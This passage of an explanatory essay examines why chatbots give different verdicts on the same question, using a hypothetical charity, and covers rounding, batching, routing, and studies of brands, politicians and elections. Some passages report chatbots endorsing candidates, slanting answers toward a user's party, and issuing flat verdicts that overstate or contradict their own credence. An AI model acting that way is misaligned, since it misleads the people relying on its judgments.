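Temperature zero removes the random draw, but computers also round, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same eight numbers have 102 different sums, depending on the order of addition.

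The order varies because a server processes many users' requests together, in a *batch*. To keep the chips busy, the software divides its sums differently for small and large batches. Software is *batch-invariant* if it adds up the numbers for each request in the same order at any batch size, and most of the software in use is not. The scores behind Harbour Aid's verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, though the answer contains no information from their questions. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't see or control the batch.

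Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference would not have to change a verdict. When the company used batch-invariant software, all 1,000 responses were identical.

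Such effects matter mainly when several tokens have a real chance of being chosen. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside other prompts, using four main models and four types of chip. Token probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, shrinks the effect near 0 and 1. For a choice between two tokens, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) × d. A change of 0.05 would shift a 60% probability by about 1.2 percentage points, but a 99% probability by only about 0.05 points.

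With ordinary sampling, a shift from 60% to 61% would hardly affect Harbour Aid's flip rate. At temperature zero, rounding matters only if it changes which token ranks first. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices that a small model made alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, and in all of them the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, roughly a 51/49 choice. A coarser number format made the disturbances eight times larger, but even then only about one in a thousand exceeded 0.375, which is slightly less than the 0.4 gap in a 60/40 choice. If Harbour Aid's verdict depended on a single token, temperature zero would almost always give the same verdict.

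A long answer contains hundreds of token choices, and a near-tie in any one of them can change the rest. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a model on school maths problems, 53.8% of complete answers differed somewhere depending on whether the model processed the problem alone or in a batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then diverged rapidly after the first mismatch. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

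Responses with different wording often give the same verdict. The first pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* showed that verdicts can vary even at temperature zero. Rounding is a likely cause, although outsiders can't rule out other changes inside a provider's system.

Rounding differences can come from reused calculations as well as from batching. Servers often save intermediate calculations and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text, though they still generate a new answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this practice on multi-step tasks, sending one request at a time so that batch size could not vary. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. For one model, reuse changed the output in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% with a compressed four-bit version. On maths problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right,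 with no detectable net change in accuracy.

Making answers repeatable slows the software down. In Thinking Machines' test, work that took ordinary software 26 seconds took batch-invariant software 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a server handling eleven requests, where making one request repeatable cut the output for all of them by 56%. Their alternative generates text at normal speed, then checks it only for requests that need repeatability and redoes any part that fails. Even if providers removed the randomness, a close verdict would still be close.

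### Search results, updates and routing

The 100 runs on Harbour Aid all had the same information. If the chatbot had searched the web instead, different runs might have judged the charity on different evidence. Suppose half of the runs find a page about the complaint and call the charity trustworthy 35% of the time, while the other half miss the page and call it trustworthy 85% of the time. The overall share of "trustworthy" verdicts is again 60%. Two donors whose chatbots read the same pages would get opposite verdicts 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 48% for two donors chosen at random.

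Runs often find different evidence because the model chooses different things to look up. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined a company's document-search assistant and traced 8,092 pairs of diverging answers to the first step at which the two runs acted differently. In 43.9% of pairs, that step was a search, and differences in how the assistant planned its searches were the main cause of inconsistency. A run that searches for "Harbour Aid complaint" will read different pages from one that searches for "Harbour Aid accounts". Some of the variation that seems to come from the web therefore comes from sampling when the model chooses its searches.

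Search engines also add variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that identical queries sent to a search engine twice within a short interval returned noticeably different results. The results differed more when the queries were a week apart.

*TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well models find research papers and sort them into categories. When 12 models worked from papers that the researchers supplied, their scores on one measure had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points over three runs. Scores varied more when models had to find the papers themselves. Because these scores are averages, they can hide larger changes in single answers.

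Two requests to the same chatbot may also reach different models, for example through *routing*, in which the provider's system chooses a model for each request. Hydari and Iqbal list routing and model versions among the causes that a user of a hosted service usually can't remove by fixing the random numbers. Suppose a provider sends 60% of requests to a model that always calls Harbour Aid trustworthy and 40% to a model that never does. Users would see a 60/40 split in verdicts even though each model is consistent, and lowering the temperature wouldn't change that split.

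A tester who records the time of every run can often spot an update, because the share of "trustworthy" verdicts shifts at one point and stays near the new level. Routing can vary from one request to the next, so ruling it out requires access to a fixed model version. Hydari and Iqbal describe these causes but don't measure them, and it is unclear how much they contribute to flips in real verdicts.

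### Why the two verdicts were close to begin with

None of this explains why Harbour Aid's odds are 60/40 rather than 99/1. How much a verdict varies seems to depend on the case as well as on luck. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, disputes whose verdicts varied across identical runs also tended to have verdicts that flipped more when the researchers edited the story, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. Verdicts were most likely to flip when no one was at fault.

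A verdict on a charity might be close for at least four reasons. The model may have little evidence about the charity, or good evidence that points both ways. The standard may be vague, since a charity can be trustworthy with money but not in how it handles complaints. Or the facts and the standard may be clear, but people with different values would weigh them differently. A tester could try to tell these reasons apart by changing one thing at a time and running the prompt again.

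| Reason | Change to the prompt | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Replace the charity's name with a made-up one | The split stays near 60/40 |
| Conflicting evidence | Supply the record without the complaint, then without the audits | 95% "trustworthy" without the complaint, 10% without the audits |
| Vague standard | Ask about one kind of trust at a time | 97% yes on spending donations as promised, 8% yes on handling complaints openly |
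| Contested values | State how much a serious complaint should count | 95% "trustworthy" if the long-term record comes first, 5% if one serious complaint is disqualifying |

The second test, removing the complaint, can't separate conflicting evidence from contested values, because it would also end any disagreement over how much weight the complaint deserves. A better test is to add an invented official finding that the complaint was true. If the verdicts split because the audits and the complaint conflicted about what happened, the finding should settle most of the split. If the split remains after the tester has also specified the kind of trust, the likely explanation is a difference over values, which more facts about Harbour Aid wouldn't resolve.

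A split verdict caused by thin evidence or a vague standard reveals almost nothing about the party judged. A small, honest charity might get a 60/40 split because few people have written about it, and any charity might get one if the question mixes two kinds of trust. If Harbour Aid's split comes from conflicting evidence, and the model has the record right, there are serious points both for and against the charity. A split caused by contested values reflects the charity less directly, because although it has done something that people judge differently, the exact split depends on how the model weighs those values. Even a split that comes from conflicting evidence may not count as an honest expression of uncertainty.

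Asking the model why its verdicts varied is a poor substitute for these tests. When Esakkiraja and colleagues changed a model's decision by altering its internal activity, the written reasoning often justified the new decision rather than contradicting it. A model could likewise convincingly attribute its varying verdicts to conflicting evidence about Harbour Aid when the real cause was something else.

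Some splits may have no good reason, as the trivial turning points in GPT-3.5's answers suggest. A tester could check by restarting answers at each sentence, as Macar and colleagues did with the CVs, to find where the verdicts separate. A split over how serious the complaint was probably reflects the evidence or the values involved, but one that starts at an opening bracket has nothing to do with Harbour Aid.

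## What tests on politicians, companies and brands have found

As of December 2026, no large published study appears to have asked a model the same verdict question about many named people, many times each. Some similar studies repeat an identical prompt but ask for a list of brands or a score for a policy, while others cover thousands of people but ask about each one only once. Many also let the user, the date or the model change between runs, which makes it hard to tell how often one person would get different answers by asking the same question twice.

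### Brand recommendations

A chatbot that lists the best hospitals for cancer care gives a favourable verdict on each hospital it names. In January 2026, Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a marketing software company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, published a test of how often such lists repeat. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, volunteers ran 12 prompts a total of 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, with 60 to 100 runs per prompt on each platform. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* gives the number of volunteers as 600. The prompts asked for recommendations on subjects including chef's knives, hospitals and marketing consultants. Two runs of the same prompt produced the same list less than once in 100 times, and the same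 list in the same order about once in 1,000.

These figures are weak evidence about any single brand, because two lists differ if even one name does. Suppose ten brands each appear in 80% of answers, independently of one another. The chance that two answers match on a given brand, by both including it or both omitting it, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but the chance that they match on all ten is only 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. In the actual data, some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands appeared in 60% to 90% of answers, which gives flip rates from 0.48 down to 0.18. A hospital that appears in 60% of answers has the same split as Harbour Aid. However, being left out is a weaker verdict than "not trustworthy". Some answers named only two or three options and others ten or more, so a hospital could be left out just because the list was short.

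Fishkin concluded that tracking a brand's rank in AI answers is worthless, but that how often it appears may be meaningful. Part of the difference is that a frequency is averaged over many runs, while a rank comes from one answer. But some brands also appeared often when the wording changed. The researchers asked 142 people to write their own prompt about headphones for a travelling relative, and hardly any two were alike. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple still appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers.

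The volunteers used their own accounts and settings by design, because real users do the same. Some of the variation may therefore come from differences between users, such as saved history or location, rather than between runs. Mixing users can only raise the average flip rate, so the figures are more likely to overstate run-to-run variance than to understate it.

Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility* describes a follow-up that came closer to isolating run-to-run variance. Mike Sonders, who founded a company that sells AI search data, ran 12 prompts about business software 100 times each. Sonders used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, so saved history could not affect the answers, but each run came from a different internet address. On average, an answer named about ten brands, and the 100 answers to a prompt named 44 different brands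 in total. Only about five of these appeared in at least 80% of the answers. Those five would fill four or five of the ten places in an average answer, so the other 39 would each appear in about one answer in seven on average.

The brands that appeared consistently were mostly large companies, such as QuickBooks and Xero for accounting software. In crowded categories, 72% of the brands appeared in fewer than a fifth of the answers. More specific prompts hardly narrowed the pool of brands. Sonders suspects this is partly because ChatGPT has too little information about most of them to be more selective, so thin evidence may be one cause of the variation. Sonders suggests that companies monitoring themselves run each prompt about five times, enough to tell whether a brand appears rarely, sometimes or nearly always. Five runs are too few for a brand like Harbour Aid. If it appears in 60% of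 answers, it will appear in at least four of five runs about a third of the time and look like one of the dominant brands.

### Presidential actions, scored twice a day

The cleanest measurement of run-to-run variance on a political subject comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026). For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbots to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations by their long-term effect on the country, from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). Two of the five were the same model, Claude Opus 5, at different effort settings. Each chatbot got the same prompt twice in a row each day, in a fresh temporary chat each time, so the difference between the two sets of scores is due to run-to-run variance.

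| What differed | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Only the run | 0.27 to 0.39 points (Mistral 0.55) |
| The run, the day and the order of the 40 actions | 0.08 to 0.20 points more than the run alone |
| The same, but 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 points in total (Mistral about 1.0) |
| The chatbot, on the same day | 0.67 to 0.88 points (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

Running the same prompt twice rarely produced scores of opposite sign. This happened in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Two different chatbots disagreed in sign 4.3% of the time on average. These figures do not count a change from +1 to 0, so a three-way verdict of good, neutral or bad must have changed at least as often.

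Here too, answers disagree more on a minority of actions than on average. When Vasilyev pooled answers from all chatbots and days, the expansion of parole and asylum admissions under Joe Biden got a positive score in 54% of them, a negative score in 29% and zero in 17%. Two answers drawn at random from that pool would have opposite signs 31% of the time (2 × 0.54 × 0.29). Some of that disagreement is between chatbots that may each be fairly consistent, so the figure for a single chatbot could be much lower.

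Verdicts on people may vary more than these scores did. Vasilyev's prompt specified what to measure, over what period and on what scale, whereas a question like "Is this senator honest?" leaves all of that to the model. The chatbots also scored all 40 actions in one answer, so earlier scores could serve as reference points for later ones. When the order of the actions changed overnight, the scores moved more than they did between two runs on the same day. Vasilyev attributes the larger change mostly to the new order, because a day's news is unlikely to alter the effect of something a president did years ago.

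Every chatbot ranked the four administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Barack Obama's, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Donald Trump's first and −2.95 for Trump's second. Rerunning the prompt would reproduce that ranking whether it reflects the administrations' records or a bias, so the consistency of the scores isn't evidence that they are fair.

Vasilyev also found that the services changed without notice. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days it gave August 2026, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers for five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A user who asked once before and once after such a change could easily mistake it for random variation.

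### Thousands of political figures, one answer each

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on named people. The test covered 3,991 politicians, activists and other figures with 19 models, using each of the six official UN languages that a given model supported. The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

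Buyl and colleagues used two stages because models often refused direct requests for a moral evaluation. In the first stage, they gave the model an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In the second, they opened a new conversation, showed the same model its own description as something that "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose from five labels between "very negative" and "very positive". For Snowden, Claude chose "neutral". The method therefore measures the attitude a model infers from its own description, which may differ from the verdict it would give a user who asked for one.

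The clearest differences were by the model's country and language. American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) have since looked for a different political bias, whether models lean toward democracy or authoritarianism.

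These results don't show how often a verdict would change between runs. Buyl and colleagues collected 307,307 responses, which equals 3,991 people times 77 combinations of model and language, so each of the 19 models described each person once per language. If Claude's single English answer on Snowden was "neutral", the same prompt might produce "neutral" in 99 runs out of 100 or in 51.

This matters more for results about one person than for averages over many. A comparison of how American and Chinese models treat one person rests on at most six American answers and four Chinese ones, so a few unusual answers could shift it noticeably. Averages over the many figures who share a political label, such as support for the European Union, are much more reliable because the random variation largely cancels out. A tester could also easily use the two stages to find where any variation arises, by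 rating one saved description many times to see how much the rating varies, then generating many descriptions to see how much the descriptions vary.

### Elections, dates and users

A public dataset from the 2024 US presidential election may contain the closest thing to repeated verdicts on named politicians. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost every day from July to November, collecting over 16 million responses according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. They asked the models which candidate best fitted each of 27 descriptions, which covered traits such as trustworthiness, competence and divisiveness. The models tended to link Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable".

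Cen and colleagues averaged these answers across prompts and over weeks or months. They did not count how often a model named different candidates on different days. Someone could still count this, since each model gave about 100 answers to each question. The count would cover only three candidates and models released before July 2024, and it would not separate variation between runs from changes over time. For the eight models without internet access, the date could affect answers only through changes to the model or the service.

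Answers from several Claude and GPT models shifted together on September 3, and Cen and colleagues could not identify why. Answers also varied irregularly from day to day, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero for these eight models. They treat the source as unknown. Rounding differences are one obvious candidate.

Some of the day-to-day differences could affect a reader's opinion of a candidate. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether any recent stories about Biden might affect the election, one answer focused on poor polling and the investigation into his son Hunter. A later answer listed classified documents, Biden's age and the economy, and warned of damage to his reputation for trustworthiness, even though the model had received no news in between.

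Researchers at Princeton tested ChatGPT on the 2026 midterms, separating run-to-run variation from the effect of the user's history. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that put questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The extension asked each question twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. With no indication of which answers had used memory, two judge models then rated how far each answer favoured one party, from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican).

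As Bellibatlu and colleagues did with wording, the project attributed to memory only the difference beyond that between two answers with the same setting. This extra difference was about 0.1 points, or 0.12 standard deviations. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. These preliminary results suggest that memory has a small but real effect on political slant.

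Without the repeated answers, the effect of memory would have been easy to overstate. In one of the project's examples, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a perfectly balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. Someone who saw only those two answers would probably attribute the whole difference to memory, but another run with the same setting might also have produced a different answer.

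A separate MIT project is recording what major AI systems tell different voters. In September 2026, Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy and were still working out how to analyse the data.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency. It found only a handful of clear consistency failures, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The questions concerned facts and civic topics such as voter ID, so most failures would be errors rather than changes of verdict. Consistency was much worse in a 2024 audit by Makhortykh and colleagues, which Vasilyev cites.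 The accuracy of three chatbots on disinformation about the war in Ukraine varied between new chats for up to 53% of prompts.

### When the model declines to judge

The Princeton questions included "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?", asked after the user had named the issue they cared about most. Of 576 answers to questions like this, only two contained an outright endorsement. Both came with memory on, but if half of the answers used memory, both endorsements would fall in that half by chance a quarter of the time. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates. The two findings could both be true, because the Princeton team tested only ChatGPT, and endorsements may be more common with other chatbots or more insistent users.

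Models usually give no verdict on a question like this, and a test that records only "yes" and "no" cannot record that outcome. Suppose a model calls a third invented charity trustworthy in 45 of 100 runs, calls it untrustworthy in 30, and declines to judge in 25. Discarding the refusals gives the same 60/40 split as for Harbour Aid, with a flip rate of 0.48. Counting refusal as a third outcome raises the flip rate to 1 − (0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25²), or about 0.65. Yet two donors would get opposite verdicts only 2 × 0.45 × 0.30 = 27% of the time. A tester should report all three figures, because getting no verdict affects a donor differently from getting a misleading one.

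Several of the studies above remove refusals before analysis. When a chatbot refused to score the presidential actions or broke the required format, Vasilyev reran the prompt in a new chat. Buyl and colleagues dropped 14% of their responses because the description was a refusal or didn't match the person. In two of their examples, a safety filter stopped Gemini from describing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and YandexGPT referred the user to a web search when asked about Hunter Biden. Removing refusals is sensible when measuring political leanings but risky when measuring stability, because models probably refuse most often on controversial people, and verdicts about those people may also be the least stable.

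A prompt can also suppress refusals. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticised a paper on ChatGPT's politics in which the model never refused to give an opinion, and attributed the lack of refusals to the paper's highly constrained prompt. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused more often when the prompt asked for an open-ended paragraph than when it asked for an argument or for evidence.

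Refusals also depend on the product. Cen and colleagues found that in 2024, when asked which candidate best fitted a trait, the GPT models refused most often and Gemini least often. In the same year, Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found nearly the reverse for the UK general election, with ChatGPT generally answering and Gemini often declining. The two studies asked different questions and also accessed the models differently. Cen and colleagues used the interface for software developers, while ordinary users go through an app, where a company can add its own restrictions.

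An AI can favor one side even when it declines to give a verdict. Almost none of the Princeton answers told anyone how to vote, but they leaned towards the user's party through what they emphasized. Cen and colleagues counted an answer of "unsure" as a refusal, along with answers that named nobody on the list. A good test would record a refusal such as "I can't discuss candidates" separately from an assessment such as "The evidence on this candidate is too mixed to say", because only the second tells the user something about the candidate.

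### The missing experiment

Between them, these studies have used nearly all the parts that a proper test would need.

| Study | Who or what it covered | What differed between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| SparkToro and Gumshoe | Brands, hospitals, consultants | Run, user, settings |
| Sonders | Software brands | Run, internet address |
| Vasilyev, same-day pairs | Presidential actions | Run |
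| Buyl and colleagues | 3,991 political figures | No repeats with the same model and language |
| Cen and colleagues | Three presidential candidates | Run, date |
| Algorithms+Elections Project, same-setting pairs | Senate candidates and political news | Run |
| Full Fact | Facts and civic topics | Run, date |

Only two of these tests ran the same prompt more than once under the same settings. One is about actions rather than people. The other measures slant with two answers per setting, which is too few to estimate how often ChatGPT would give each verdict on a particular candidate.

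The experiment that would fill the gap is affordable. A tester could take 300 real names, divided among politicians, companies and charities, and ask five models "Is this person (or organization) trustworthy?" in two wordings, 100 times each. That makes 300 × 5 × 2 × 100 = 300,000 answers, slightly fewer than Buyl and colleagues collected in 2024. The design would need several safeguards:

- The names should range from famous to obscure. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which had models predict candidates' poll ratings, found that they agreed with one another more about Trump than about Harris, and suggests that heavy coverage of Trump may be the reason. A few invented names would show what the models do with no record to judge.
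- Each question should have its own conversation. AI Snake Oil warns that putting dozens of questions into one prompt can change the answers.
- The main test should fix the model version and switch off memory and web search. A smaller one should use the consumer apps with search on, since that is how most people ask.
- The runs for every name should be spread randomly over the same few days, with the time of each recorded, so that a silent update like those Vasilyev found doesn't pass for run-to-run variance.
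- The tester should let the models answer freely, then sort the answers into favourable, unfavourable, undecided and refused. People should check a sample, and no one should rerun a prompt because the model refused.

A smaller version would start with 20 runs for each combination of name, model and wording, or 60,000 answers, and add 100 more only where the first 20 disagreed. If a fifth of the combinations disagreed, the total would be 120,000. The tester would have to estimate the split from the new runs alone, because combinations picked for disagreeing will tend to look more unstable in the first 20 runs than they are. A combination that gave 20 matching answers could still give a different verdict in as many as 14% of runs.

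The results should show the flip rate for every name as well as the average. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a simpler summary for political topics, the share of prompts whose repeated answers fall on both sides of neutral. Like the unanimity rate, that share depends heavily on the number of runs.

Before running any prompts, the tester should also ask a panel of informed people to judge the same names. If the models' verdicts change between runs mainly for names that divide the panel, the changes would at least follow real disagreement about the record. If the verdicts change just as often for names the panel agrees on, or for invented names, something other than the record is causing the changes.

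## Is a sampled verdict an honest report of uncertainty?

A defender of Harbour Aid's 60/40 split could argue that it is what honesty looks like in a doubtful case:

1. The evidence about Harbour Aid is mixed.
2. A good judge with this evidence would be uncertain.
3. The model's verdicts vary in proportion to that uncertainty.
4. The variation therefore expresses the uncertainty.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) defend a general version of this view. They argue that because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, making it give one fixed answer hides how uncertain it is. But they defend variation only if the frequencies of different answers are stable and reflect the model's uncertainty rather than rounding errors in the hardware. By the same reasoning, a split that comes from routing users between two models does not reflect uncertainty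 about Harbour Aid.

The evidence about Harbour Aid is mixed by assumption. Other split verdicts may not reflect mixed evidence, because a model can also give different verdicts from run to run on a charity it has almost no information about.

Whether a good judge would be uncertain depends on what makes the question hard. If the audits and the complaint conflict over what happened, the judge should be unsure of the facts. If people disagree about how much one complaint should count, the judge could know every fact and need to explain a choice of values instead of expressing doubt. If "trustworthy" is too vague, a good judge would ask what the subject is being trusted with.

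Mixed evidence does not determine an exact probability either. After reading the same file, one careful judge could put the chance that Harbour Aid deserves trust at 55% and another at 80%. So the claim about proportion is the hardest to support, because it requires the model's 60% to match a probability that the evidence doesn't settle.

### Does the spread track anything?

Models vary more on harder questions. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) reports that several models, given 8,000 questions on 300 topics, answered less consistently on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. But the researchers compared answers to rephrased, translated and related questions, so the result concerns wording and language rather than reruns of the same question.

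*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that edits to the story tended to flip verdicts most often in disputes where the verdict also varied between runs. The same disputes also seemed to be difficult for different models. When one reasoning model rechecked its conclusion about a dispute, the others did too 85.2% of the time. Agreement between models was 24.6% where rechecking was heavy and 81.7% where it was light.

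A wide spread is therefore some evidence that a case is hard. That isn't enough to show that a sampled verdict is an honest report of uncertainty, because the spread could widen in hard cases and the verdicts could still split 60/40 where 80/20 would be right.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make the main argument against treating how often a model gives an answer as its *credence*, or degree of confidence in a claim. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, researchers may infer a credence of about 95%. But the frequency also depends on the temperature, which a user or developer chooses. A low enough setting could turn Harbour Aid's 60/40 split into nearly unanimous verdicts without changing what the model had learned.

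Keeling and Street accept that a tester could avoid this distortion by sampling at the training temperature, typically 1, and from every token rather than only the most likely ones. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies reliably reflect a credence, though they don't rule one out.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a formula for the opposing view, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 45% and "no" has 30%, the model's credence is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. The formula is only an approximation, and it assumes that a model has beliefs. Keeling and Street reject a nearly identical one because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an opinion. They add that equivalent wordings can give different numbers. "Is Harbour Aid trustworthy?" gets a yes in 60% of runs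 and "Can people trust Harbour Aid?" in 45%, so the method would find that the same model leans toward yes on the first wording and toward no on the second.

The format of the request can matter even more. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, but in only 9.2% when the prompt contained just the story. It is hard to see why the format would change these frequencies so much if they measured the models' uncertainty about who was at fault.

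How often a model gives an answer does not always reflect the evidence for it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, note that GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. This does not mean it is 60% confident in 7. They also review research in which models were told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models could repeat that figure, but the probabilities from which they sampled their own coin flips did not match it. In other work they review, each stage of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant reduced the variety of its answers. Similar verdicts across runs may therefore result from that training rather than from good evidence.

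So Harbour Aid's split is a reasonable sign that the model's verdict is a close one, but it doesn't measure how likely the charity is to deserve trust.

### One user, one run

Even if the proportions were perfect, variation between verdicts would not be enough to express the uncertainty. Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, then tells 60 of 100 callers that it will rain and the other 40 that it won't. The forecaster's call log would contain the right percentage, but no caller would hear it. The forecaster should instead tell each caller that the chance of rain is 60%.

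The donor who asks about Harbour Aid is in the same position as a caller. Even a donor who knew that the model's verdicts varied in proportion to its uncertainty could learn little about that uncertainty from one verdict. Suppose the model calls half of all charities "trustworthy" in 60% of runs and the other half in 95%. If a donor gets "trustworthy", there is still a 39% chance that the charity is one of the close cases, since 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

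Hu and colleagues distinguish *confidence*, the probability that a specific answer is correct, from *uncertainty*, the spread of belief over all possible answers. A flat "Harbour Aid is trustworthy" suggests high confidence in that answer, even if the model's belief is widely spread. Joshi and colleagues argue for keeping the variation, but they observe that people typically run a model once per input and cannot easily average over many runs. Their argument is much stronger for researchers who test models and can draw hundreds of answers than for a donor who asks once.

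### The cost of matching

Giving each answer as often as it is likely to be right is called *probability matching*, and people often do it in experiments. It has a cost even for a judge whose probabilities are correct. Suppose a judge is rightly 60% sure that the favourable verdict is the correct one, and answers "yes" at random 60% of the time. The judge is right when the answer is "yes" and the truth is favourable, or when both are unfavourable:

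0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A judge who always answers "yes" is right in 60% of such cases. If "yes" is correct with probability p, a judge who randomly answers "yes" with the same probability is right p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is one minus the flip rate (the chance that two runs disagree).

| Probability of the likelier answer | Right if the judge matches | Right if the judge always gives the likelier answer |
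|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |

Stating the probability does better than always answering "yes" or matching (answering "yes" at random 60% of the time). A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. When 60% of the claims are true, a judge who always answers "60% likely" averages 0.24. If "yes" counts as 100% and "no" as 0%, always answering "yes" averages 0.40 and matching averages 0.48.

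One limit of this argument is that it assumes the judge's lean is correct. If the lean is mistaken, randomness makes the judge right more often. For example, if the favourable verdict had only a 40% chance of being right, a judge who always gave it would be right 40% of the time, while one who gave it in 60% of answers would be right 48% of the time.

Matching also prevents everyone from being wrong together. If 100 donors ask about Harbour Aid and the model always calls it trustworthy, either all 100 get the right verdict or none do. With a 60/40 split, about 60 get the right verdict if the charity is trustworthy and about 40 do if it isn't. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid misleading every donor at once might accept fewer correct verdicts on average. Random answers can also help a judge who learns from the results, because they occasionally test the less likely option, but a chatbot that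 never finds out how a donation turned out learns nothing from this.

A weaker objection is that one kind of error may do more harm than the other. If endorsing a bad charity did twice as much harm as condemning a good one, the judge should answer "not trustworthy" even if the charity is 60% likely to be trustworthy. That is still one fixed answer, and it has lower expected harm than any random mix of the two verdicts.

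The argument fails most clearly when a verdict has no right answer. If people disagree about how much a complaint against Harbour Aid should count, the model can't be right 52% or 60% of the time. Variety might then be welcome. Jared Moore, who led the Stanford study, told Stanford HAI that "often, we don't want perfect consistency" and that models should represent a distribution of ideas. But if the aim is to represent a range of views, an answer that describes two of them helps a donor more than an answer that picks one at random. If the aim is to agree with informed people, 60% of whom trust Harbour Aid, the majority verdict would match a randomly chosen member of that group 60% of the time, and a sampled verdict would match 52% of the time.

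### Lying, misleading and overstating

Honesty here requires at least that a speaker doesn't lie, doesn't mislead, and states the degree of confidence they actually have.

To lie is, roughly, to assert something one believes to be false. If a model has no beliefs, neither verdict on Harbour Aid is a lie. Someone making the defence from uncertainty can't easily give this reply, because that defence treats the frequencies as a sign of what the model believes. If the model has a credence of 60% that Harbour Aid is trustworthy, then in the 40 unfavourable runs it flatly asserts something it considers less likely than not. A person who leaned towards trusting a charity but told a donor that it was untrustworthy would come close to lying.

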